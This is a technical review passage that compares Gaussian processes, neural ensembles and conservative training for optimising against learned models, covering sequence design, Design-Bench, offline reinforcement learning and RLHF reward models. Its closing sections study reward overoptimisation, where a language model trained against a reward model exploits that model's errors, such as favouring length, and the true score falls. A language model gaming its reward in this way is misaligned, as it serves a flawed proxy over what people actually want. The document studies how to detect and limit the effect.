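*A survey and benchmark of high-dimensional Bayesian optimization of discrete sequences* (González-Duque, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared Gaussian process methods with simple searches that use no model. In the sequence problems, a protein-like string scores between 0 and 1 depending on how much of certain hidden patterns it contains. Each search had 300 evaluations, after 10 initial measurements for the shorter sequences and 1,000 for the longest. The table gives the average best score over five runs.

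| Method | 5 positions | 15 positions | 64 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed evolution (no model) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Genetic algorithm (no model) | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian process, scaled prior | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| TuRBO | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Bounce | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Directed evolution here means mutating the best sequence found so far. Bounce uses an overlap kernel and gradually increases the number of dimensions it searches. At 15 positions, the standard deviations across runs ranged from 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the differences between methods are within the noise. No method made much progress at 64 positions. Bounce solved a problem with 25 positions and five options at each in all five runs, although directed evolution came close, averaging 0.97.

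The standard Gaussian process and TuRBO searched one-hot inputs as if they were continuous, while directed evolution mutated the sequences themselves. The standard Gaussian process may therefore have done poorly on short sequences partly because of the search rather than the model. *Framework and Benchmarks for Combinatorial and Mixed-variable Bayesian Optimization* (2023) introduces MCBO, a software framework that helps with this problem by letting researchers build a method from separate parts and change the surrogate while keeping the candidate search fixed.

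González-Duque and colleagues also tested 25 objectives for small molecules, using an autoencoder to turn each molecule into a code of either 128 or two numbers. With 128 numbers, an evolutionary search and a Gaussian process with a sparse prior did best, and the standard Gaussian process did far worse. With two numbers, the standard Gaussian process was among the best methods. Its average score was higher than with 128 numbers on 16 objectives and lower on six, despite having 100 evaluations instead of 300. The smaller code gave the Gaussian process a problem it could learn from few measurements, although such heavy compression must lose information.

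Methods that searched the discrete notation directly did much worse on these molecules, but they had no pretrained autoencoder. The comparison is also unfair to Bounce, which ran out of memory after as few as 40 evaluations.

More recently, Benjamins et al. (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization for Protein Sequence Design*, found that simple Gaussian processes with sequence kernels matched large pretrained protein models on a standard benchmark, with much less computation. Doumont and colleagues report that their linear methods for combinatorial inputs perform about as well as leading Gaussian process methods and run at least 100 times faster. Li and colleagues had earlier seen no clear disadvantage for Gaussian processes on their three problems with discrete inputs.

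González-Duque and colleagues did not test neural ensembles. The string-kernel and embedding Gaussian processes that ensembles outperformed in 2021 predate the scaled length-scale prior. As with continuous inputs, these studies offer little direct evidence on how ensembles compare with the best current Gaussian processes.

### Calibration and greedy selection

Greenman and colleagues tested seven uncertainty methods on three large protein data sets and made the test sequences differ from the training sequences in several ways. An ensemble of five convolutional networks was often among the most accurate of the neural methods but also among the worst calibrated. Gaussian processes and Bayesian linear regression were often better calibrated. On the hardest tests, most methods' uncertainties had almost no rank correlation with their errors.

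Other studies found ensembles to be well calibrated. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, neural ensembles were the best calibrated of the four models. *Designing Biological Sequences via Meta-Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization* (2022) reports that convolutional ensembles were better calibrated than other surrogates in the vast majority of rounds. The findings may conflict partly because Greenman and colleagues used only the members' standard deviation as the ensemble's uncertainty, but compared the predictions with noisy measurements. Intervals that leave out the noise will be too narrow even if the standard deviation captures the model's own uncertainty exactly.

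There is little sign that better calibration produced better designs. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the deep kernel model found the best proteins when the inputs were language-model embeddings, although it had the largest errors and the worst calibration. Yang and colleagues suggest that calibration over all 160,000 variants may be a poor indicator of a model's ability to find the best one. Most of those variants are poor, and a search needs good predictions for the best ones.

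Greenman and colleagues also compared acquisition rules. Each search began with a random tenth of a training set and repeatedly added sequences from the rest. The goal was to find the 100 best. The upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling almost always beat random selection, but neither ever beat greedy selection, which took the sequences with the highest predictions. The upper confidence bound usually did about as well as greedy selection, and Thompson sampling usually fell between greedy and random.

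Thompson sampling may have produced weaker results because Greenman and colleagues gave each sequence its own independent random draw. Among 10,000 mediocre sequences, each with a predicted mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest draw averages about 3.9. That would beat most draws for a promising sequence with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. White and colleagues found the same rule worked best for neural architectures, but they applied it to at most 1,000 candidates, all mutations of good designs.

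This test favoured greedy selection in two ways. The initial data sets were large, with thousands of sequences in one case, so the models could identify promising regions from the start. The searches also chose only from sequences that someone had already measured, which kept them away from strange ones. With less data, greedy selection is more likely to miss a region whose value the model underestimates. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether uncertainty helped in earlier successful protein campaigns, because, as Greenman and colleagues point out, those campaigns did not include a comparison with greedy selection.

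A greedy batch can also contain many near-copies, which add little information. *Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* identifies this as a weakness of existing methods. In simulations on 20 proteins, the FolDE method found 23% more of the top tenth of mutants than the best alternative. Most of the gain came from first training the model on a protein language model's scores, and diversifying the batches had a limited effect. Better predictions again seem to have mattered more than a more careful acquisition rule.

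### Data, sequence length and representation

On small data sets, whether an ensemble or a Gaussian process works better probably depends on the available representations. Ensembles were the more consistent choice with 96 to 480 measurements of four-position proteins, while Gaussian processes with a Tanimoto kernel did at least as well as neural models on small sets of molecules. If experts already have a good measure of similarity, a Gaussian process can use it from the first measurement. If the engineer has only a one-hot sequence, an ensemble is a sensible default, although a Gaussian process on a few chemical descriptors is worth trying too. Exact Gaussian processes become impractical with tens of thousands of measurements. Greenman and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to fit one to their largest data set.

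Sequence length mainly affects the search. With four or five variable positions, the engineer can score every sequence, and the choice of surrogate matters most. With 64 positions and a few hundred new measurements, none of the tested Gaussian process methods made much progress, and there is no evidence that an ensemble would have done much better. Restricting the search to a few mutations of known good sequences keeps it where predictions are more reliable, but it also rules out distant designs.

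Language-model embeddings are not a safe default for either kind of surrogate. In Greenman and colleagues' tests, they improved the ranking of sequences in only 21 of 51 cases, often those where the test sequences differed most from the training data. Gruver and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which embedding models failed on the later rounds of a search. Before the first batch, an engineer can check whether embeddings help by training on the less mutated or lower-scoring sequences and testing on the rest. The engineer can also use those held-out sequences to check whether adding disagreement to the mean finds more of the best sequences than the mean alone.

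## Optimising designs and policies against a frozen model

When the model is frozen, no new measurement will correct an overestimate, so the engineer can guard against overestimates only through how they train the model and search it. The evidence on whether ensembles help comes mainly from design benchmarks and from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from a fixed log of past experience. Ensembles have usually done better than a single ordinary network in both settings, but some ways of training one network more cautiously have done at least as well as ensembles.

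### How gradient ascent inflates a prediction

Suppose a design is a single number $x$, and the true objective is $2x - x^2$, which peaks at 1 when $x = 1$. All the measured designs lie between 0 and 0.5. Most networks are built from piecewise-linear units, so their predictions follow straight lines far enough from the data. A network that fits these measurements well might predict $0.75 + (x - 0.5)$ for every $x$ above 0.5. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 then increases $x$ by 0.1 at each step.

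| Steps | $x$ | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 3.0 | 3.25 | −3.00 |

A search against a frozen model can find the best possible design in its first five steps and then, in the next ten, lose more than it gained. The engineer sees only the predictions, which rise steadily throughout. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tracked the true score during such searches. Gradient ascent on an ordinary network did well if stopped after the right number of steps, but its designs soon got worse if it continued.

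Staying among the measured designs would avoid the problem but miss the peak at $x = 1$. Going beyond the data can work when the objective is a sum of separate parts. The measurements may then include the best choice for each part but not the best combination, and a model that learns the parts can combine those choices.

### What each ensemble rule does to the gradient

Now suppose five members all predict 0.75 at $x = 0.5$, but beyond it their predictions rise with slopes of 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8. If $g_m$ is the gradient of member $m$, a search on the ensemble mean follows the average of the $g_m$. A search on the minimum follows the gradient of whichever member is currently lowest. For the pessimistic score $\mu - \beta s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the members' predictions, the gradient is

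$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (1 - \beta z_m)\, g_m ,$$

where $z_m$ is the number of standard deviations by which member $m$'s prediction exceeds the mean. Members with low predictions get more weight, and any member more than $1/\beta$ standard deviations above the mean gets negative weight.

In the example, neither the mean, the minimum nor the pessimistic score stops the search at the best design, $x = 1$. The mean has a slope of 1.0, so the search goes wrong exactly as it did with one network. The minimum has a slope of 0.2, so the search takes 25 steps instead of five to reach the best design, and 75 instead of 15 to reach the worthless design at $x = 2$. The pessimistic score has a slope of 0.46 when $\beta = 1$. If $\beta$ exceeds 1.86, the slope is negative and the search never leaves the data.

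Averaging, the minimum and the pessimistic score all give the members' gradients weights that add up to 1, so none of them reduces a slope error that all the members share. The minimum can stop a search only if at least one member's prediction falls in the direction the search is moving; a difference in how steeply the members' predictions rise is not enough.

The pessimistic score also assumes that disagreement keeps growing with distance from the data. Feng (2022), in *A cGAN Ensemble-based Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Model for Offline Model-based Optimization*, tested this with five generative networks trained on data from an industrial process. Each network produces a distribution of outcomes. As Feng randomised more and more of the input variables, the discrepancy between the networks' distributions rose at first but fell once the inputs were far enough from the data. Beyond that point,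 a penalty on the discrepancy pushes the search further from the data.

Part of the reason may be the way Feng measured discrepancy. The squared Hellinger distance between two normal distributions whose means differ by 2 is 0.39 if both have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.03 if both have a standard deviation of 4. When all members predict a lot of noise, the distance between them is therefore small even if their means are just as far apart, whereas the variance of the means would be unchanged. Feng's remedy was to give a very low score to any input at which the members' average predicted spread exceeded a threshold, such as the largest value in a validation set.

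### Ensembles on Design-Bench

In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) compared a single network with ensembles on eight design tasks. Two are to design short DNA sequences that bind to a protein (TF Bind 8 and 10). The others are to design a molecule (ChEMBL), the architecture of an image classifier (NAS), the formula of a superconductor, the body shapes of two simulated robots (Ant and D'Kitty), and the 5,126 weights of a controller for a hopping robot (Hopper). For most tasks, the training data exclude the best known designs.

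The single-network method ran 200 steps of gradient ascent from each of the 128 best training designs. The ensemble methods ran the same search on the mean or minimum prediction of five networks. Bayesian optimisation fitted a Gaussian process and proposed designs by expected improvement, but it took the values of those designs from a learned network instead of measuring them. The method could therefore exploit that network's errors, and its acquisition rule favoured uncertain designs. The benchmark did not include a Gaussian process with a pessimistic score, or an ensemble with a penalty for disagreement.

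The table gives the true score of each method's best design out of 128, averaged over eight runs. A score of 1 matches the best design in the full data, including the hidden part. The last column is for conservative objective models, which change how a single network is trained.

| Task | Best training design | One network | Ensemble mean | Ensemble minimum | Gaussian process | Conservative model |
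|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| ChEMBL | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| NAS | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Ant | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| D'Kitty | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
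| Hopper | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 1.39 | 0.55 | 2.06 |

The ensembles clearly did better than one network on Ant and probably on Hopper, where the scores varied a lot between runs. The apparent gain on ChEMBL is doubtful, because the single network's unnormalised score in the paper (32,515) is close to those of the ensembles (33,715 for the mean and 32,617 for the minimum). The differences on the other tasks were small. Taking the minimum, which is a form of pessimism, had no clear advantage over taking the mean on any task.

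On NAS, all three gradient methods ended at an accuracy of 63.8%, about the same as the best training architecture, while Bayesian optimisation reached 70.4%. The Gaussian process's average over tasks is misleading because it depends heavily on Hopper. Over all eight tasks it averages 0.72, against 0.77 for the ensemble mean, but without Hopper it leads by 0.75 to 0.65. A standard Gaussian process would struggle with Hopper's 5,126 inputs because of the problems with distance in high dimensions described earlier.

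Scoring the best of 128 designs can hide over-optimisation, because a single good design gives a high score even if the other 127 fail. The median design's score shows the problem more clearly. The next table gives medians for the three robot tasks, with the Hopper figures from the 2021 paper.

| Task | Best training design | One network | Ensemble mean | Ensemble minimum | Gaussian process | Conservative model |
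|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| D'Kitty | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The gradient searches started from the best training designs, and on these tasks the typical design they produced was much worse than its starting point. Ensembles reduced the decline but did not prevent it. An engineer who can build only one robot would do better to copy the best one in the data than to build a typical result of any of these gradient searches on an ordinary network or ensemble.

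Details of the search mattered too. Gradient ascent on one network did 1.4 times worse on Hopper when Trabucco and colleagues did not put inputs and scores on a common scale. They also used a fixed number of gradient steps, because they had no way to choose it from the data alone.

### Training one network to be cautious

A conservative objective model is a single network trained to give low predictions where a search is likely to go. During training, 50 steps of gradient ascent from the training designs find inputs that the current network overrates. The network then minimises

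$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{searched}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[f(x)]\Big).$$

The first term fits the network to the measurements. The second lowers predictions at the inputs that the search found, and raises them at the training designs so that predictions don't fall everywhere. As the network changes, the search finds new inputs where predictions should be lowered. The engineer also takes 50 steps in the final search, so that it stays in the region where training lowered the predictions.

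Training adjusts the weight $\alpha$ to keep the difference in brackets below a limit. For continuous designs the limit is 0.5, so 50 steps of ascent may raise the average prediction by at most half a standard deviation of the training scores. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$ and under assumptions about the network and the smoothness of the objective, predictions at the searched inputs are on average no higher than the true values. Predictions for individual designs can still be too high.

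This approach doesn't depend on networks disagreeing, so it can lower an overestimate that every member of an ensemble would share. But it lowers the predictions for good and bad designs alike. In the one-number example, nothing in the training indicates that $x = 1$ is excellent and $x = 2$ is worthless, so training can only make the prediction rise less steeply.

In the 2021 paper, the conservative model averaged 0.985 over seven tasks, compared with 0.852 for the ensemble mean, 0.829 for the ensemble minimum, 0.750 for one ordinary network and 0.629 for Bayesian optimisation. Almost all of its lead over the ensemble mean came from Ant and Hopper. In the later Design-Bench results, the conservative model beat both ensembles on all three robot tasks but lost to both on superconductors. It also needed fewer attempts on Hopper, where it came close to its best result with 55 designs, while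 an ordinary network needed about twice as many to reach its own, lower best.

*RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) makes the network smoother instead of lowering its predictions. It first trains the network to fit the data despite random noise in the inputs and small changes to the weights in the most harmful direction. Then, before each step of gradient ascent, it adjusts the weights to make the gradient at the current design smaller while keeping the prediction there nearly the same. This should remove narrow spikes that a search could climb, but a smooth network can still overestimate the objective across a broad region.

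Yu and colleagues tested methods on six tasks and scaled the results so that the best training design scores 1. RoMA averaged 1.71, NEMO 1.69, the conservative model 1.59 and plain gradient ascent 1.24. NEMO is a kind of ensemble in which each member trains on the data plus a different hypothetical score for the design under consideration. If the networks can fit very different scores for that design equally well, the data evidently do little to determine its true score.

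RoMA's tests did not include the mean or minimum of an ordinary ensemble, so they do not show whether RoMA beats either. They also weaken the case for conservative models, because plain gradient ascent slightly outscored the conservative model on both Ant and D'Kitty. *RoMA* used an earlier version of the benchmark, with 12,300 designs for Ant instead of 25,009. The ranking of these two methods reverses between versions of the same task, so it is weak evidence about which method to choose for a new task. In the published results, conservative training has a modest advantage over simple ensembles, mostly on simulated robots.

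### Problems with the benchmark, and later work

Design-Bench scores new superconductors and molecules with random forests because it cannot synthesise them. The forests are trained on more data than the competing methods are given. On held-out data, their predictions had rank correlations with the real measurements of about 0.92 for superconductors and 0.71 for ChEMBL, but those data contained ordinary designs, not ones that a search had pushed to extremes. A random forest predicts an average of outcomes in its training data, so even a physically impossible formula gets a plausible critical temperature. A method can therefore score well on these tasks with designs that would fail in a laboratory.

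Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that their learned scorers may be inaccurate. In a 2025 review, Kim and colleagues describe such scorers as vulnerable to manipulation. They also criticise the two DNA tasks, where every sequence has a real measurement, for being so restricted that simple gradient ascent does very well. Neither criticism applies to the three robot tasks, which use a physics simulator and are the ones where conservative training did best.

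Several later methods let the members of an ensemble influence one another. In two methods from 2023, the networks label designs near the current one and share the most reliable labels with each other, and the search then follows the networks' mean prediction. A third method from that year looks for a direction that suits all the members when their gradients conflict. Other researchers train networks to rank designs instead of predicting exact scores, since a search mainly depends on which design is better. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) also treats the problem as ranking.

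The number of optimisation steps is still hard to choose. Kim and colleagues describe a proposal to train a classifier to tell new designs from the original data, and to stop when it can do so too easily. This avoids relying on ensemble disagreement, but a design can be unlike the original data and still be good.

The review concludes that simple ensembles and dropout do not estimate uncertainty well enough for offline design. It also notes that most benchmarks report only the final score, so they cannot show whether a method succeeded through better uncertainty estimates, a better search or luck. Its recommended alternatives include a second model that learns to predict the first model's errors. This second model could learn errors that all ensemble members share, but it would need measured examples of them from the regions the search explores.

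### Policies learned from a fixed log

In offline reinforcement learning, the training data is a log of states, actions and rewards. Many methods train a network to estimate a value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. They then adjust the policy $\pi$, the rule for choosing actions, to favour actions with high estimated values. This optimises the policy against a learned objective, and it tends to favour actions that the network overrates.

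Errors can also accumulate. The training target for $Q(s,a)$ is $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$, where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state, so the network learns partly from its own estimates. If choosing the highest-valued action adds an overestimate of 0.1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total error grows to 9.9. (Researchers in this field call learning from one's own estimates "bootstrapping", which has nothing to do with resampling data.)

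*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) applies a penalty for uncertainty inside a learned simulator. An ensemble learns to predict the next state and the reward, and the policy practises in the resulting simulation with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

If the penalty is at least as large as the harm the simulator's errors can cause, the policy's penalised return in simulation is a lower bound on its real return. In the practical version, $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts for its own output, so it measures predicted noise rather than disagreement between the members' mean predictions. Feng objects to penalties on total predictive uncertainty because they make a policy too cautious wherever an industrial process is noisy, even with plenty of data.

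### How shared targets can turn pessimism into optimism

Other methods train an ensemble of value functions and combine their estimates pessimistically. Many also put this combination in the training target, so every member learns from the same pessimistic estimate. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that sharing the target this way can raise values instead of lowering them.

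Their argument uses very wide networks. Let $Q_i$ be the list of member $i$'s values at the next states in the log, with the actions that the policy would take there. After the member has fitted targets $y_i$, these values are

$$Q_i = C y_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where the matrix $C$ describes how the fitted targets affect predictions at the next states, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what remains of the member's random initial function. The $\varepsilon_i$ average zero over members, and their standard deviations form a list $s$.

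With independent targets, each member computes its targets from its own values, $y_i = R + \gamma Q_i$, where $R$ is the list of rewards. Solving for $Q_i$ gives $(I - \gamma C)^{-1}(CR + \varepsilon_i)$. At the end, the engineer subtracts the standard deviation of these values from the ensemble's mean, so the result is never above that mean.

With shared targets, every member uses $y = R + \gamma L$, where $L$ is the mean minus the standard deviation. The members then differ only by $\varepsilon_i$, so $L = C(R + \gamma L) - s$. Solving for $L$ gives

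$$L = (I-\gamma C)^{-1}CR - (I-\gamma C)^{-1}s .$$

The first term is the value without pessimism. The second is the penalty, which equals $s + \gamma C s + \gamma^2 C^2 s + \dots$. The entries of $s$ are positive or zero, but $C$ can have negative entries, so the penalty can be negative.

A log with two transitions is enough to show this. Suppose all rewards are zero and $\gamma = 0.9$. The second transition leads to a completely unfamiliar state, where the members' standard deviation is 1. The shared pessimistic value there is $-1$, so the target for the second transition is $-0.9$. The first transition leads to a state where the standard deviation is 0.1 and the network's prediction is $-0.5$ times the value it learned for the second transition. Lowering the second target to $-0.9$ therefore raises the prediction at this state to $0.45$. Subtracting the standard deviation gives a "pessimistic"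 value of $+0.35$, although every reward in the log is zero. With independent targets, the value would be $-0.46$.

Ghasemipour and colleagues checked how easily this happens by generating 1,000 small random data sets for linear models. They discarded those in which the values might grow without limit, and 221 of the rest gave a bonus instead of a penalty for at least one action. The data were artificial, but the effect did not need a carefully constructed example.

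### Independent targets in practice

Their own method, MSG, gives each member its own targets and trains the policy to maximise the mean minus four or eight standard deviations. It can also add a term that lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of logged actions, much like the second term in a conservative objective model. (Both methods took this idea from earlier work on conservative value functions.)

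The hardest tests used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The log contained many wandering routes, and the robot received a reward only near the goal, so the policy had to combine parts of different routes. The table gives scores for MSG with 4 and 64 networks and for IQL, a leading method that does not use a large ensemble.

| Maze and log | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
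| Small, varied | 62 | 77 | 82 |
| Medium, standard | 71 | 83 | 90 |
| Large, standard | 40 | 47 | 73 |
| Large, varied | 48 | 58 | 71 |

With shared targets, the same ensembles failed completely on the maze tasks, although the code differed by only two lines. On easier walking and running tasks, four networks with a shared mean-minus-deviation target did worse than one network. With four networks, a shared minimum did as well as MSG, but with 64, its performance dropped sharply in 7 of 12 settings. MSG's results on these tasks barely changed with ensemble size.

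The MSG scores come from the best settings for each task. Those settings differed between tasks, and an engineer with only a log could not find them by trial and error. The ensemble also needed the extra term when the log contained only expert behaviour, because a log without bad actions gives the members little basis for predicting that an action would be bad.

MSG's 64 separate networks trained at about a ninth of the speed of one. Networks that share most of their weights, including BatchEnsemble, were faster but unreliable in the mazes. BatchEnsemble's members also barely disagreed in the image tests described earlier.

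Shared targets sometimes work. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) got strong results on walking and running tasks by using the minimum of a large ensemble as the shared target, though one task needed as many as 500 networks. Part of the benefit comes from the larger penalty that more members produce, since the lowest of 500 normal draws averages 3.0 standard deviations below the mean.

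An and colleagues reduced the number of networks they needed to between 10 and 50 by adding a training term that discourages the members' gradients with respect to the action from pointing in the same direction. If all the gradients point the same way, a small change in the action can raise every member's value, including the lowest, as in the example with five slopes. When the gradients vary more, any change is more likely to lower at least one member's value.

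These results date from 2020 to 2022, and later work has found that a large ensemble is not essential. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to imitate a fixed random network on the logged states and actions, then penalises the policy for actions where the imitation is poor. The method performed about as well as ensembles on standard offline tasks. Its penalty measures only how unfamiliar an action is, rather than disagreement between value functions.

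## Ensembles of reward models for language models

Developers of language models also optimise against a frozen model. They cannot ask a person to judge every output during training, so they fit a network, the reward model, to a fixed set of human preferences and train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Almost all reward models start from a pretrained language model, so the members of an ensemble usually share most of their training, which limits how much they can disagree.

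### From comparisons to a trained language model

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers use such choices. They take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

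$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}},$$

so a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If only the last layer changes, this is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

A reward model trained on preference pairs is fitted only to score differences, so adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt doesn't change the fit. These arbitrary offsets can distort some ensemble rules, such as taking the lowest score. If one member scores two answers at 1 and 2, and another scores them at 7 and 6, the lowest-score rule uses only the first member's scores, purely because of the offset. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.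 The mean doesn't need this fix, since an offset shifts every answer's mean equally.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights, usually with an algorithm called PPO that takes many small steps. To keep the trained model $\pi$ close to the starting model $\pi_0$, developers normally subtract a penalty for drift and maximise

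$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The optimal solution gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. A response that starts with a probability of 10% and scores 2 points more than every alternative rises to 45% with $\lambda = 1$ and to 86% with $\lambda = 0.5$. The penalty limits the change, but a response that the reward model overrates by 2 points gains just as much as one that is truly 2 points better.

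### How the true reward rises and falls

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a very large number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They used its preferences to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored its responses with the gold model.

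The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the drift, the curves for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning were close to

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and all the gain is gone at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses all its gain at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the drift. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully at up to $n = 60{,}000$.

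Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall. With such errors, a higher score would still mean a higher true value on average, though the increase would be smaller than the score suggests (see the formulas in the opening section). Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answers.

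Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same drift. Adding a drift penalty did not change the gold score at any given drift, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

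Retraining on fresh comparisons should help more. If the developer retrains the reward model $k$ times at equal distances, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the formula gains a term $\beta d \log k$. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would give 2.4 times a single round's improvement. This calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

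Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much drift a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a drift of at most $K$, the expected gain is at most

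$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

If 300 of the comparisons are relevant to a typical prompt ($pM = 300$), drift beyond about 6.4 cannot raise this limit. Doubling that drift threshold would take about 180,000 relevant comparisons. In this model no ensemble can exceed the limit, because it holds however the developer uses the data.

The model leaves out generalisation. In the model, a comparison gives information only about the responses compared, whereas real reward models learn features that many responses share. Still, the predicted growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted experiments well. Aouad and colleagues' formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments that used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

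### A direct test of bootstrapping

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether bootstrapped reward models disagree where they are wrong. Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model (417 million parameters in the main experiments) with a new final layer of random weights. They trained all the layers on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, bootstrapping these comparisons with the double-or-nothing weights (2 or 0) described earlier.

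The first experiment used the ensemble to decide which comparisons to label. At each step, a selection rule chose one of 16 randomly drawn unlabelled comparisons, until 4,096 had been chosen. One rule chose the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%, another chose the one on which the ensemble members disagreed most, and a third used Thompson sampling. None of the rules was significantly better than choosing at random, on either Reddit posts or news articles.

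A prediction near 50% can mean that people are split, in which case another label adds little. Disagreement between ensemble members should separate this aleatoric uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty. To test this, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from these probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured how far each prediction was from the true probability.

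The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and reached a maximum of 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, so an ordinary calibration check would not have revealed this weakness.

Bootstrapping tended to raise the correlation slightly compared with random seeds alone, but the difference was not significant for models of 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. This is discouraging because the noise in these comparisons was very uneven, and bootstrapping had helped with uneven noise in the image tests by Dwaracherla and colleagues. However, those gains were in joint predictions, which Gleave and Irving did not score.

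Gleave and Irving attribute this to all the members starting from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning changes that model only modestly, so it needs few comparisons, but the members also stay alike. In earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, which used no pretrained language model, choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement helped in about three quarters of simulated robot and Atari tasks. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one.

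They also suggest that thousands of members might give adequate uncertainty estimates, since the correlation rose with ensemble size. But if the members' predictions are normally distributed, a variance computed from three members has a typical relative error of 100%, compared with 22% for 42 members. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from measuring the same disagreement more precisely, and little of that benefit remains after 42 members.

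### Pessimistic scores

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained a language model against an ensemble, which Gleave and Irving had not done. Their design was like that of Gao and colleagues. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and the language model had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five members that saw the same data and differed only in their random seeds. They rejected resampling because training on less data makes each member worse.

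One study compared three ways of combining the ensemble members' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It also used a version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed at random, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

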